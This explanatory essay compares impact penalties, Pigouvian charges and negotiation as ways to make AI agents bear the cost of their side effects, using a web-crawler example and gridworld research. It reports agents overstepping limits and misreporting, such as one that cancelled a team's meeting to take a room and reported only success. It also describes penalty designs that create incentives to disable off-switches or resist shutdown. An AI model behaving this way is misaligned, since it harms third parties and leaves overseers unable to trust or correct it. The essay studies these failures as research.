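# Penalties and negotiation as ways to make AI agents bear the cost of their side effects

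## Side effects as costs that fall on others

AI agents are programs that act on their own towards a goal someone has set, for example by sending requests to websites, editing files, booking rooms or placing orders. A side effect is a change that an agent causes but that is not part of its assigned task. Some side effects harm people, firms or other agents who had no say in the task, so whoever decides how to act does not bear the whole cost of the decision. There are two families of remedies for this problem. In the first, a designer builds a penalty for such side effects into the agent's objective, or an authority charges a set price for them. In the second, whoever suffers the harm (the affected party) makes a deal with the agent or with its principal, the person or firm it acts for. The first family draws on machine learning and the economics of pollution, and the second on the economics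 and law of disputes between neighbours.

### What a reward leaves out

Designers often state an agent's goal as a reward, a number that scores outcomes, and the agent looks for the actions that score highest. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave what became a standard example of a side effect. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If only moving the box earns reward, the robot will probably knock over the vase, because the reward doesn't count the damage and even a tiny saving of time outweighs it. The designer can add a negative reward for breaking vases, but the room also contains electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list everything a robot might damage.

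In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They compare a reward to a contract that cannot cover every contingency because its drafters fail to foresee some cases, find others too costly to write down, and leave out terms that no court could verify.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyze what strong optimization does to the things a reward omits. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, the agent's reward includes only some of them, and limited resources mean that more of one attribute leaves less for the others. They prove that if the optimization settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, spend the freed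 resources on a rewarded attribute and score higher, so the optimization would not have settled.

In one example, the designers of a system that recommends content care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four quantities can sum to at most 100, so the best mix is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system rewarded only for the first two would push each of them to about 7.1 and, if zero is the floor, drive diversity and well-being to 0, for a total of about 14.1. In the general model, lowering an attribute always frees resources, no matter how low it already is. Under a further condition on preferences and resources, the loss can be arbitrarily large if the floor is low enough.

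The model covers only rewards that omit an attribute entirely. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) addresses this limitation by giving conditions under which a reward that responds to every attribute still leads to catastrophe. In a simpler setting, the paper describes an agent that controls two railway switches with four possible combined settings. The agent values three settings exactly as people do but wrongly ranks the fourth, a crash, highest, so a strong enough optimizer picks the crash. The paper's theorems concern optimization pushed to its limit and don't establish how much damage ordinary agents do now.

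*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models by starting a task on a computer system and then giving an agent a second task that needed the same disk space, processor, file lock or meeting room. In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished its own task and broke the existing one. One agent, asked to book a room for eight people, found that a recurring team meeting held the only suitable room. It cancelled the meeting and reported only that the booking was done. Telling agents to leave existing tasks alone lowered the rate, but not to zero. Because every case included a conflict that the agent had the power to override, the figure shows how agents behave once a conflict arises and does not estimate how often conflicts arise in ordinary use.

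### When a side effect is an externality

Some side effects hurt only the principal. In a test from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), an agent noticed that about 398 megabytes of disk space remained, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway and filled the disk. The user bears that damage and has a strong reason to correct or replace the agent. The team that lost its meeting room can't correct or replace the agent that took it.

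Economists call the second kind of harm an externality, an uncompensated cost or benefit to someone who took no part in the decision. In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou described cases in which one person, while providing a paid service to another, incidentally harms third parties who cannot enforce compensation. Factory smoke was one of his examples. *Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) applies the idea to computing, defining an externality as an effect on outsiders that the objective function does not reflect. Internalizing an externality means making the decision-maker count that cost as its own.

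A better-written reward will not by itself stop an agent from harming others, because the agent can do exactly what its principal wants and still harm them. A robot's owner wants it to spare her vase, and the reward omits the vase only because writing everything down is difficult. With an externality, the principal may have no wish to include the missing term. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses the example of faulty car brakes, which endanger pedestrians as well as the people who bought the car. A firm's customers can punish it for the harm they suffer themselves, but harm to non-customers costs the firm less than it costs society, so the firm can be expected to spend too little on preventing it.

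Side effects and externalities overlap but are not the same. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues called avoiding side effects a proxy for what people really care about, which is avoiding negative externalities. "If everyone likes a side effect," they wrote, "there's no need to avoid it." A rule against all change would stop an agent from doing harmless or welcome things. Breaching a permission is also different from causing harm, and *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) separates the two by counting office agents' unauthorized actions without judging how much damage those actions did.

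Some losses to outsiders may need no remedy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the outsiders whom an agent's purchase order can affect, including workers whose safety depends on the product and a rival firm that loses revenue. Pigou would have treated these two effects differently. He argued that when a better method of production lowers a price, buyers gain what the older producers lose, so society as a whole is no poorer. By contrast, no matching gain offsets the added risk to the workers.

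### A crawler and a small website

Web crawlers, programs that visit and copy pages automatically, can impose costs on the sites they visit. Drupal's *AI Crawlers Are Crushing Your Website* (2026), a conference session on government sites, describes AI crawlers that are not malicious but arrive fast, often ignore the file site owners use to ask them to stay away, and overwhelm servers too small for the traffic. According to Cloudflare's *Why we're rethinking cache for the AI era*, AI bots often send many requests at once and scan whole sites, including pages that people rarely open. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, points out that every visit costs the site money and that crawlers bring none of the advertising revenue human readers would.

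Suppose a firm sends an agent to collect pages from a small website. The agent can crawl at full speed, crawl at half speed or stay away. The gains and losses below are invented amounts of money, all in the same unit.

| Agent's choice | Agent's gain | Website's loss | Joint total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Half speed | 70 | 10 | 60 |
| Stay away | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An unrestrained agent considers only its own gains, which are 100 at full speed, 70 at half speed and 0 if it doesn't crawl, so it crawls at full speed. Going from half speed to full speed gains the agent 30 but costs the website another 40, leaving the two together 10 worse off. Banning crawling altogether would save the website the 10 it loses at half speed but cost the agent 70. Half speed is therefore best overall, and the best amount of harm in this case is above zero. Adding the two columns assumes that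 a unit of money is worth the same to both sides, which is open to dispute if one is much poorer.

### Pricing the harm, or bargaining over it

Pigou held that the State could correct such divergences with "bounties and taxes". He cited the British duties on petrol and motor cars, whose proceeds went to the roads that the cars wore out. Later economists made the idea exact by defining a Pigouvian charge as a price per unit of harm, which an authority sets to equal the harm done to others. The crawler would owe 50 and keep 50 at full speed, or owe 10 and keep 60 at half speed, so it would slow down.

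Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that this way of thinking considers only the harm to one side. In one case, a confectioner's machinery disturbed a doctor who had set up a consulting room next door. Silencing the machinery would protect the doctor but hurt the confectioner, and the noise would have disturbed no one without the consulting room, so the harm is reciprocal. "The problem is to avoid the more serious harm," Coase wrote. That means comparing costs, whoever is in the wrong. Keeping the crawler out altogether saves the website 50 and costs the agent 100.

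Reciprocity has a practical consequence, because either side may be able to reduce the damage. Coase imagined a factory whose smoke does $100 of damage a year. A device to stop the smoke costs $90, while the neighbours could escape the damage for $40 by moving or taking precautions. A tax of $100 leads the factory to buy the device, and the cheaper solution goes unused. Websites have precautions of their own. EFF, a digital rights group, recommends caching (keeping ready-made copies of pages), static pages and limits on the rate of requests. Suppose that a cache costing 15 would remove the whole of the website's loss. Full-speed crawling with the cache would yield 85 in total. Under the Pigouvian charge, though, the agent slows to half speed, the website loses only 10, and it has no reason to spend 15 on a cache. The total stays at 60. (The base figures in the table assume that no such cache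 exists.)

The agent's side can also invest in reducing these costs. *Delegation Rights* (2026) models the cost that an automated user imposes on a platform and on third parties as *K* = *ρ*₀ / (1 + *ρ*₁*i*), where *i* is the investment on the agent's side, *ρ*₀ is the cost with no investment and *ρ*₁ is the effectiveness of each unit invested. More investment lowers the cost, but each further unit lowers it by less.

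Instead of a tax, Coase considered what the parties would arrange between themselves, which economists call Coasean bargaining. In the base example, a slowdown is worth 40 to the website and costs the agent 30, so a deal could leave both better off. If bargaining cost nothing, the parties would settle on half speed whichever of them held the legal right. Coase thought that assumption "very unrealistic", so it matters a great deal what happens when bargaining has a cost.

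### Penalty, charge and compensation

Making an agent "pay" for its side effects can mean three different things. An impact penalty is a number that the designer subtracts from the agent's reward, and nobody pays any money. If the penalty is 50 at full speed and 10 at half speed, the agent's scores are 50, 60 and 0, so it chooses half speed, but its principal keeps the whole gain of 70 and the website still loses 10. Under a charge, the principal pays money to an authority. This affects the agent's behaviour only indirectly, when the principal reprograms or instructs the agent in order to save money. Under compensation, the principal pays the website.

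| Arrangement, with the agent at half speed | Principal | Website | Authority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the agent's objective | 70 | −10 | 0 | 60 |
| Charge on the principal | 60 | −10 | 10 | 60 |
| Compensation to the website | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Although the totals are equal, the arrangements differ in who bears the loss and in the incentives they create. A website owner who recovers the full loss has no reason to buy even a cheap cache, while one who recovers nothing will buy protection whenever it costs less than the damage. Coase complained that economists treated taxes and compensation as interchangeable.

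A penalty works without anyone knowing whose agent it is, but a charge or a claim for compensation requires identifying who is responsible for the agent. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a badly configured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it for everyone else. The company can see the traffic but cannot tell who is behind it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises a related difficulty for taxes, since many effects of AI are spread so thinly over so many people that they are hard to trace.

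All three arrangements produce half speed because the example supplies the figures 50 and 10, so a comparison between them has to begin with who could know those figures. A designer who sets a penalty before deployment has probably never heard of the website. A tax authority would need detailed knowledge of individual preferences, and Coase could not imagine how anyone would assemble it. The website knows its own loss best, but it has a motive to exaggerate once a claim brings it money. Who receives the payment therefore affects what anyone can learn about the harm, as well as who ends up richer. Slowing the crawler from full speed to half speed adds only 10 to the joint total, so an arrangement that spends more than 10 on measuring the harm, tracing the owner and settling the terms does worse than leaving the crawler alone.

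## How impact penalties work and where they misprice harm

A designer who can't list everything an agent might damage can penalize change in general. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the idea as a formula:

*U* = *u* − *μR*

The agent maximizes *U* = *u* − *μR*, where *u* scores the assigned task, *R* measures how much the agent changes the world, and *μ* is the penalty weight, which later papers write as *β* or *λ*. Armstrong and Levinstein had very powerful systems in mind. Even filtering spam could be a dangerous goal for such a system, because shutting down the whole internet would achieve it. They capped *u* but not *R*, so that success at the task could never make up for an enormous impact.

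To use the formula, a designer has to choose a baseline (the state of the world with which to compare the actual one), a deviation measure (a way of computing the distance between the two) and the weight. Armstrong and Levinstein took as their baseline a world in which the AI never turned on. They imagined the start signal passing through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI compares the world it expects if the signal gets through with the world it expects if the gas blocks it. For the deviation measure, they suggested describing the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. *R* is the largest difference that turning on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of their values. They hoped that a system couldn't take over the world without disturbing many of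 these quantities, even if none of them matters in itself.

Later researchers replaced this scheme with measures that a program can compute, and tested them in gridworlds, small simulated worlds where an agent moves from square to square.

### The choice of baseline

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent began. It works well if the agent is the only thing that causes change. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses a gridworld sushi restaurant to show what can go wrong otherwise. A conveyor belt carries a dish one square further after each of the agent's moves, and a hungry person eats the dish when it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square and can get there equally fast with or without touching the dish. Once the person has eaten, nothing can restore the starting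 state, so an agent penalized for departing from that state can do better by taking the sushi off the belt. The paper calls this interference, meaning that the agent stops someone else's harmless action because the action would change the world.

The inaction baseline removes this incentive by comparing the current world with the one that would exist now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the empty dish no longer counts against the agent. But this baseline creates another bad incentive, called offsetting. In a second gridworld, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for lifting it off. Under the baseline the vase breaks, so the intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent can avoid further penalties by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt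 to break.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. It compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent receives one penalty when it rescues the vase and none for leaving it alone afterwards. Comparing only a single step would miss delayed damage, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on a belt. The agent therefore also compares two simulated futures, one in which it takes the action and then stops, and one in which it doesn't act at all.

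This repair can leave an agent with no reason to prevent harm it has set in motion. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. The agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. Once it is outside, the vase will also break if it does nothing, so closing the door would not reduce its penalty, and it walks away with the door open. The paper therefore recommends comparing with inaction from the start after all.

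In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out that an agent should not offset (undo) the intended result of its task, such as by breaking a vase it was meant to rescue, but should offset by-products of its actions, such as by closing a door it opened along the way. Existing baselines either allow both kinds of offsetting or remove the incentive for both. One suggested solution is to allow offsetting but keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays completed. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the agent a reason to resist being shut down after it finishes.

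Doing nothing can also be dangerous. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that research on side effects uses the baseline to measure impact, not as a standard of good performance. The difference matters for an agent driving a car along a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash at almost any moment. Krakovna and colleagues note that such an agent would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway.

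### Measuring the deviation

One crude measure of deviation is whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. If it can't, the penalty takes its maximum value, so the agent gets the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. The same problem occurs in a gridworld where a box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner and can't move it again. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right, where it can still move it. But moving the box back leaves the agent on the other side of it, so the agent can't return exactly to the starting state after either route. Both routes therefore get the same penalty, and the agent takes the shorter one.

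Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues introduced, instead adds up everything that the agent has put out of its own reach. In a world without chance events, let reach(*s*, *x*) be *γ*ⁿ, where *n* is the smallest number of steps from state *s* to state *x* and *γ* is a number slightly below 1. If there is no way to get to *x*, its reachability is 0. For an actual state *s*, a baseline state *b* and a world with *N* possible states, the deviation is

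*d*(*s*, *b*) = (1/*N*) Σₓ max(reach(*b*, *x*) − reach(*s*, *x*), 0)

Suppose *γ* is 0.99 and a state is ten steps from the baseline, so its reachability is about 0.90. If the agent makes that state unreachable, it adds 0.90/*N* to the deviation. If the agent only increases the distance to twenty steps, the reachability falls to about 0.82, which adds less than 0.09/*N*. Pushing the box into a corner makes every state in which the box is elsewhere unreachable, so the penalty is larger than for pushing the box to the right.

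Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, looks at goals instead of states. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its real task, and they can be random. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the best total score on goal *i* that the agent could still achieve after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent's ordinary reward *R* then becomes *R*′:

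penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

*R*′(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* · penalty(*s*, *a*) / Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

Breaking a vase makes every goal that involves the vase harder to achieve. An agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will therefore often stay able to pursue the one its designer should have given it, even if nobody has written that goal down.

The vertical bars mean that the agent is penalized as much for gaining abilities as for losing them. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that disables its off-switch keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply. The drawback is that the agent is also penalized for improving things. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) instead combines the stepwise baseline with a penalty on negative effects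 only.

The future-tasks method of Krakovna and colleagues gives the agent a bonus for what remains possible. The agent imagines that its current task ends and that a new one begins in the world it leaves behind:

bonus(*s*) = *β* · *D*(*s*) · Σᵢ *F*(*i*) · *γ*ⁿ

Here *F*(*i*) is the probability that the next task will be task *i*, and *n* is the number of steps needed to complete that task from state *s*. *D*(*s*) is 1 when the current task has ended and 1 − *γ* before then. If the agent breaks a vase, it loses the bonus for every task that needs the vase.

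On its own, this bonus would encourage the agent to take the sushi, because a future task might need it. The researchers therefore add an imaginary second agent, which does nothing during the current task and then attempts the same future task. They replace *n* with the larger of the two agents' step counts. Someone eats the sushi while the second agent does nothing, so that agent can never complete a future task that needs it, and the first agent earns no bonus for saving it. The researchers prove that this version gives no incentive to interfere in any world without chance events.

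### What the experiments found

In the experiments of Krakovna and colleagues, agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes. The researchers averaged the results over 20 runs and scaled the scores from 0 for the undesired behaviour to 1 for the desired behaviour. In the sushi restaurant, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Agents with a starting-state baseline scored 0 under both relative reachability and attainable utility, so the penalty caused the behaviour it should have prevented. In the vase world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, while five of the eight penalties with an inaction baseline led to offsetting. In the box world, an agent with no penalty scored 0, and relative reachability and attainable utility each raised the score to almost 1. With the stepwise baseline, both measures did well in all three worlds.

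These scores show each penalty at its best. For each one, the researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that performed best on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted. This is a fair way to compare designs, but a designer who had such a measure in practice could use it as the reward and would not need an impact penalty.

Turner and colleagues changed one design choice at a time. Their agents had 30 random auxiliary goals and a penalty weight of 0.67. The agents had to avoid five mistakes: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on its belt (offsetting), and stopping a pallet on its way to a person (interference).

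| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
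| Attainable utility, losses only | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |

All the penalized agents in the table planned nine steps ahead using a perfect model of their world. A version of the stepwise agent without such a model failed the off-switch test.

Where it could be computed exactly, the future-tasks method also produced no interference and no side effects, provided it included the imaginary second agent. When that was left out, the real agent interfered with the sushi in every episode. In a puzzle with three boxes and three coins, the exact method ran out of memory, so Krakovna and colleagues approximated it with a neural network. The approximation caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no bonus.

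*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the penalty in a much larger setting, SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent earned reward for creating or removing certain cells, and the researchers measured side effects by how much it disturbed green cells, which the reward ignored. The penalty used a single auxiliary goal, obtained from a network that compressed the agent's view of the game into one number. Across four tasks, the penalty cut side effects to about 28%, 39%, 63% and 75% of what the same learning algorithm caused without it. The agent also earned 11% more reward in the task with the 39% figure, but less in the task with the 63% figure. The researchers tested the agents in the same environments used for training, so these figures don't measure how well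 the agents would avoid side effects in new ones.

They also tried a simpler penalty based on the number of cells that differed from the starting state. In two of the tasks where little changed on its own, this penalty protected the green cells better than attainable utility did, but the agent earned less reward. In the task where new cells kept appearing at random, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing.

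### Setting the weight

In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, the agent never finishes its task if the penalty weight *λ* is above 1. Reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal and every *Q*ᵢ after that action is 0. The penalty then equals the sum it is divided by, so the fraction is 1 and the net reward for finishing is 1 − *λ*. The SafeLife agents became more cautious at a weight of 0.5 and stopped moving at higher weights.

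One way to find a good penalty weight is to start high and lower it until the agent does something useful. Turner and colleagues thought this could reduce the risk of deploying an agent that was not cautious enough. Armstrong and Levinstein had already warned that a designer could lower the weight a million times while the agent did nothing, and that the next reduction could skip the safe range and make the agent dangerous. They also doubted that a safe range always exists, since the mere news that a powerful AI had done something could change economic policy or the development of AI.

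Balancing a task against its side effects is also difficult when the two are measured in different units, as *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) points out. A weight has to convert, say, minutes saved into puddle water splashed on pedestrians, and the right rate depends on how much splashing people will tolerate.

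### A big change may do little harm

Even with a good baseline and a carefully chosen weight, an impact penalty measures how much the agent changes, which can differ greatly from how much harm it does. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs a chemical plant. The system is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste it releases, compared with a plant that is not running. Some reactions release harmless waste such as oxygen, and others release poison.

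Suppose two reactions yield the same output, but one releases 1 tonne of poison and the other 3 tonnes of oxygen. If the output is worth *P* and the penalty is *λ* per tonne released, the poisonous reaction scores *P* − *λ* and the other scores *P* − 3*λ*. The poisonous reaction scores higher at every positive *λ*, so raising *λ* far enough shuts the plant down but never makes the system choose oxygen. The same penalty would also discourage a welcome side effect, such as capturing carbon dioxide for free.

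Small actions can also have large and unpredictable effects. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits and votes for a different candidate, who wins. They argue that this should not count as a high impact, because many minor events could have swung the same election, and they propose comparing probabilities instead of particular outcomes. Lindner and colleagues add that better prediction makes the problem worse. An agent that can foresee how each of its movements will alter the weather incurs a penalty for moving at all, unless the deviation measure can distinguish a shifted cloud from a hurricane.

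Relative reachability and attainable utility are also limited because they measure what the agent itself could still do. Suppose a crawler raises a website's hosting bill. The bill affects the penalty only if the agent's model of the world includes it and it changes the agent's own options. The penalty is the same whether the owner is a large company or a volunteer who will have to close the site.

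### One weight for three websites

The crawler from the earlier example shows how much can be lost this way. Suppose the baseline is no visit and impact is measured by traffic, which is 2 units at full speed and 1 at half speed. With a penalty of *λ* per unit, the agent scores 100 − 2*λ* at full speed, 70 − *λ* at half speed and 0 if it stays away. It therefore crawls at full speed if *λ* is below 30, at half speed if *λ* is between 30 and 70, and not at all if *λ* is above 70.

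Now suppose the agent visits three kinds of site. An ordinary site has the losses used so far. A sturdy site has plenty of spare capacity and loses nothing, while a fragile site loses 150 at full speed and 90 at half speed.

| Site | Loss at full speed | Loss at half speed | Best choice (joint total) | Weight needed | Shortfall at *λ* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sturdy | 0 | 0 | Full speed (100) | below 30 | 30 |
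| Ordinary | 50 | 10 | Half speed (60) | 30 to 70 | 0 |
| Fragile | 150 | 90 | Stay away (0) | above 70 | 20 |

No single weight suits all three sites. At *λ* = 50, the agent crawls every site at half speed. At the sturdy site, the joint total is 70 instead of 100 because the agent slows down unnecessarily. At the fragile site, the agent gains 70 and the site loses 90, so together they are 20 worse off than if the agent had stayed away.

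The best compromise depends on the mix of sites. If the agent visits one of each kind, the total is 100 for a weight below 30, 110 for a weight of 50 and 0 for a weight above 70. Making the best choice at each site would give 160. But if the agent visits eight sturdy sites, one ordinary and one fragile, a weight below 30 gives 800 and a weight of 50 gives only 600. A designer who wanted the highest total would then choose the low weight, which would let the agent crawl the sturdy sites faster but cause the fragile site to lose 150.

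A better deviation measure would penalize the agent for slowing a site's responses, which would distinguish sturdy sites from fragile ones. But it would not distinguish a slow hobby page that nobody is reading from an equally slow page where patients book appointments. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) raise the penalty weight during deployment after observed losses and lower it after safe actions.

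Several agents can also do more damage together than their separate penalties reflect. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that many low-impact AIs could have a large combined impact. The ordinary site loses 10 from 1 unit of traffic and 50 from 2 units. If the loss depends on total traffic, two agents that each crawl at half speed (1 unit) cause a loss of 50, although either one alone would have caused a loss of only 10.

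### Weighting change by the people it affects

One reply to these objections is to put the affected parties' own interests into the reward. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, do this by adding a term for how well others can expect to do in the world that the agent leaves behind. When the agent finishes in state *s*, its final reward is

*α*₁ · (its own reward) + *γ* · *α*₂ · Σ *P*(*V*) · *V*(*s*)

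Each *V* is a possible account of how good state *s* is for someone else, and *P*(*V*) is the probability that this account is right. The "caring coefficients" *α*₁ and *α*₂ set the weight given to the agent's own reward and to other people's prospects, respectively.

With both coefficients at 1, no discounting and the correct losses, the crawler's score at each site equals the joint total. It would crawl the sturdy site at full speed, the ordinary one at half speed, and the fragile one not at all. A term in the agent's objective can therefore weigh harm correctly, provided it contains the losses themselves.

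Giving others too much weight also causes waste. In one gridworld, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path runs through a garden. Each crossing costs the garden's owner 20. The first agent walks through the garden if it ignores the owner, and takes a longer path around if it gives the owner a coefficient of 1. With a coefficient of 10, it also spends 50 on a fence to keep the next agent out, even though that agent's single crossing would have cost the owner only 20.

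Moderate weights did well in another experiment, where two agents needed the same key to enter a factory. When the first agent considered only its own score, it left with the key and scored −24, while the second scored −123. Returning the key would have lowered the first agent's score by 1 and raised the second's by 90, so a weight just above 1/90 was enough to make the first agent return it. The scores were then −25 and −33. With a weight above 1, the first agent let the second go ahead, and the scores became −33 and −25. The total was −58 in both cases, so the higher weight only changed which agent had to wait.

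Maximizing the sum of everyone's prospects can also leave some people worse off. In another example, several agents want to play with a doll, and the first agent decides where to leave it. To maximize the sum, it moves the doll closer to most of the others but further from one. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also tested a version that subtracts reward for making others worse off than at the start but adds nothing for making them better off. In that version, the agent leaves the doll where it is. Choosing between the two versions means deciding whether gains to some people can justify an uncompensated loss to another.

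The main difficulty is finding out what others value. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open how to obtain realistic values, though they mention observation, simulation and crowdsourcing as possible sources. They also note that different parties' rewards may be on very different scales, and that an agent might avoid finishing its task to escape the final penalty. A crawler could ask each website for its losses, but the websites might not report them honestly, which is also a problem for charges computed from reported losses.

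An agent can also learn a penalty from feedback after the fact about how severe its side effects were. In the method that Saisubramanian and colleagues describe, the designer sets a slack instead of a weight. The slack is the amount of task performance the agent may give up to reduce those side effects. With a slack of 30, a crawler that had learned each site's losses could let its task performance fall from 100 to 70 but no further. It would make the right choice at the sturdy and ordinary sites, but it would still crawl the fragile one at half speed, causing it a loss of 90. The survey calls the method unsuitable for safety-critical side effects because the task always comes first.

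### Penalties for language-model agents

Most of this research used agents that learned in small simulated worlds. For agents built on language models, *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly studied risky actions during evaluation, as in benchmarks of side effects such as *Task Success Is Not Enough*. Other work adds guards that block certain actions while the agent runs. One such guard, POLAR, applies the idea behind reachability by blocking actions that are hard to reverse instead of penalizing them. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets tool providers label their tools as read-only or destructive, but these labels are only advisory.

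*StateForge* (2026) builds something close to an impact penalty into training. Each training task comes with the exact set of changes that a correct solution would make, and after the agent finishes, a program compares its actual changes with that set. The agent gets credit for each correct change and a penalty that grows with unintended ones, and it earns the full score of 1 only if the two sets match. This score makes up 90% of the training reward, and correct formatting makes up the rest.

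A known target solves part of the baseline problem, because nobody has to guess what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The comparison covers only the changes that remain at the end, so an agent can clean up after itself without losing reward, as it should with the open front door. But a crawler that slowed a website for an hour and left its contents unchanged would also lose no reward, because the harm was temporary.

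*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent five objectives in strict order of priority, so it never trades impact against the task. The objectives are deferring to people, preserving their access to the off-switch, telling the truth, keeping its impact low (using an extension of attainable utility preservation) and doing its task. This order protects people even when the task offers a very large reward, but it also means that no benefit can justify avoidable impact. If traffic were the measure of impact, a crawler with these priorities would stay away from all three websites, including the sturdy one that loses nothing.

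### What a penalty can do without

An impact penalty doesn't require anyone to negotiate with the agent, which matters most for people who can't. A volunteer who runs a small website may never find out why it was slow, and people who will be harmed in ten years can't make an offer today. Because the penalty affects the agent's choice before any damage occurs, it can prevent harm that nobody would later have traced to the agent or sought compensation for.

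Preserving options also works without a list of what the agent might harm. In SafeLife, nobody told the agent that green cells mattered, but an unrelated auxiliary goal still reduced the damage to them in all four tasks. This approach is most useful against irreversible harm, because money paid afterwards can't restore what the agent has destroyed.

A penalty also avoids the costs of billing and negotiating, because no money changes hands. Those costs could use up the gain of 10 from slowing down at an ordinary site. If an agent visits only ordinary sites, its designer does not need to know the sites' exact losses either, because any penalty weight between 30 and 70 leads to the best result.

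## Charges computed from what others lose

A Pigouvian charge depends on the damage an agent causes rather than how much it changes. At the ordinary website, the crawler's principal pays 50 at full speed and is left with 50. At half speed it pays 10 and is left with 60, so it has its own reason to slow the agent down.

The charge also depends on the site. The sturdy site loses nothing, so the principal owes nothing and the agent crawls at full speed. At the fragile site, charges of 150 and 90 exceed the gains of 100 and 70, so the agent stays away. Across one site of each kind, the joint total is 160, compared with 110 under the best single penalty weight.

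### What the authority has to know

The authority doesn't need to know what crawling is worth to the principal, because the principal weighs that value against the charge. It does need to know what each website loses at every speed the agent might choose, not just the average loss per unit of traffic. Suppose full speed produces 2 units, and a website loses 10 from the first and 40 from the second. If the authority charges the average of 25 per unit, the principal keeps 50 at full speed and 45 at half speed, so the agent doesn't slow down. Economists therefore base the rate on the marginal external cost, which is the harm that one more unit would do to others.

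If the authority underestimates both losses by more than a quarter, the agent goes back to full speed and the joint total falls by 10. If it overestimates them, the agent still chooses half speed until the estimate reaches seven times the true loss. Beyond that, the agent stays away and the joint total falls by 60. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* adds that a state often can't make a tax depend on everything that affects the harm, so it taxes a measurable stand-in such as electricity use. A poor stand-in can discourage harmless activity and tax harmful activity too little. The revenue also doesn't reach the people harmed unless the law reserves it for them.

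An authority could also start with a rough charge and correct it as it goes. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, propose this update for each player:

new charge = (1 − *β*) · old charge + *β* · current externality

A player's current externality is how much a small increase in its activity raises everyone's total cost, minus how much it raises the player's own cost. Because *β* is small, the charges change more slowly than the players' behaviour. The authority needs no model of how the players learn, but it must be able to measure both effects at the players' current behaviour. If the charges and behaviour settle, the total cost is as low as possible.

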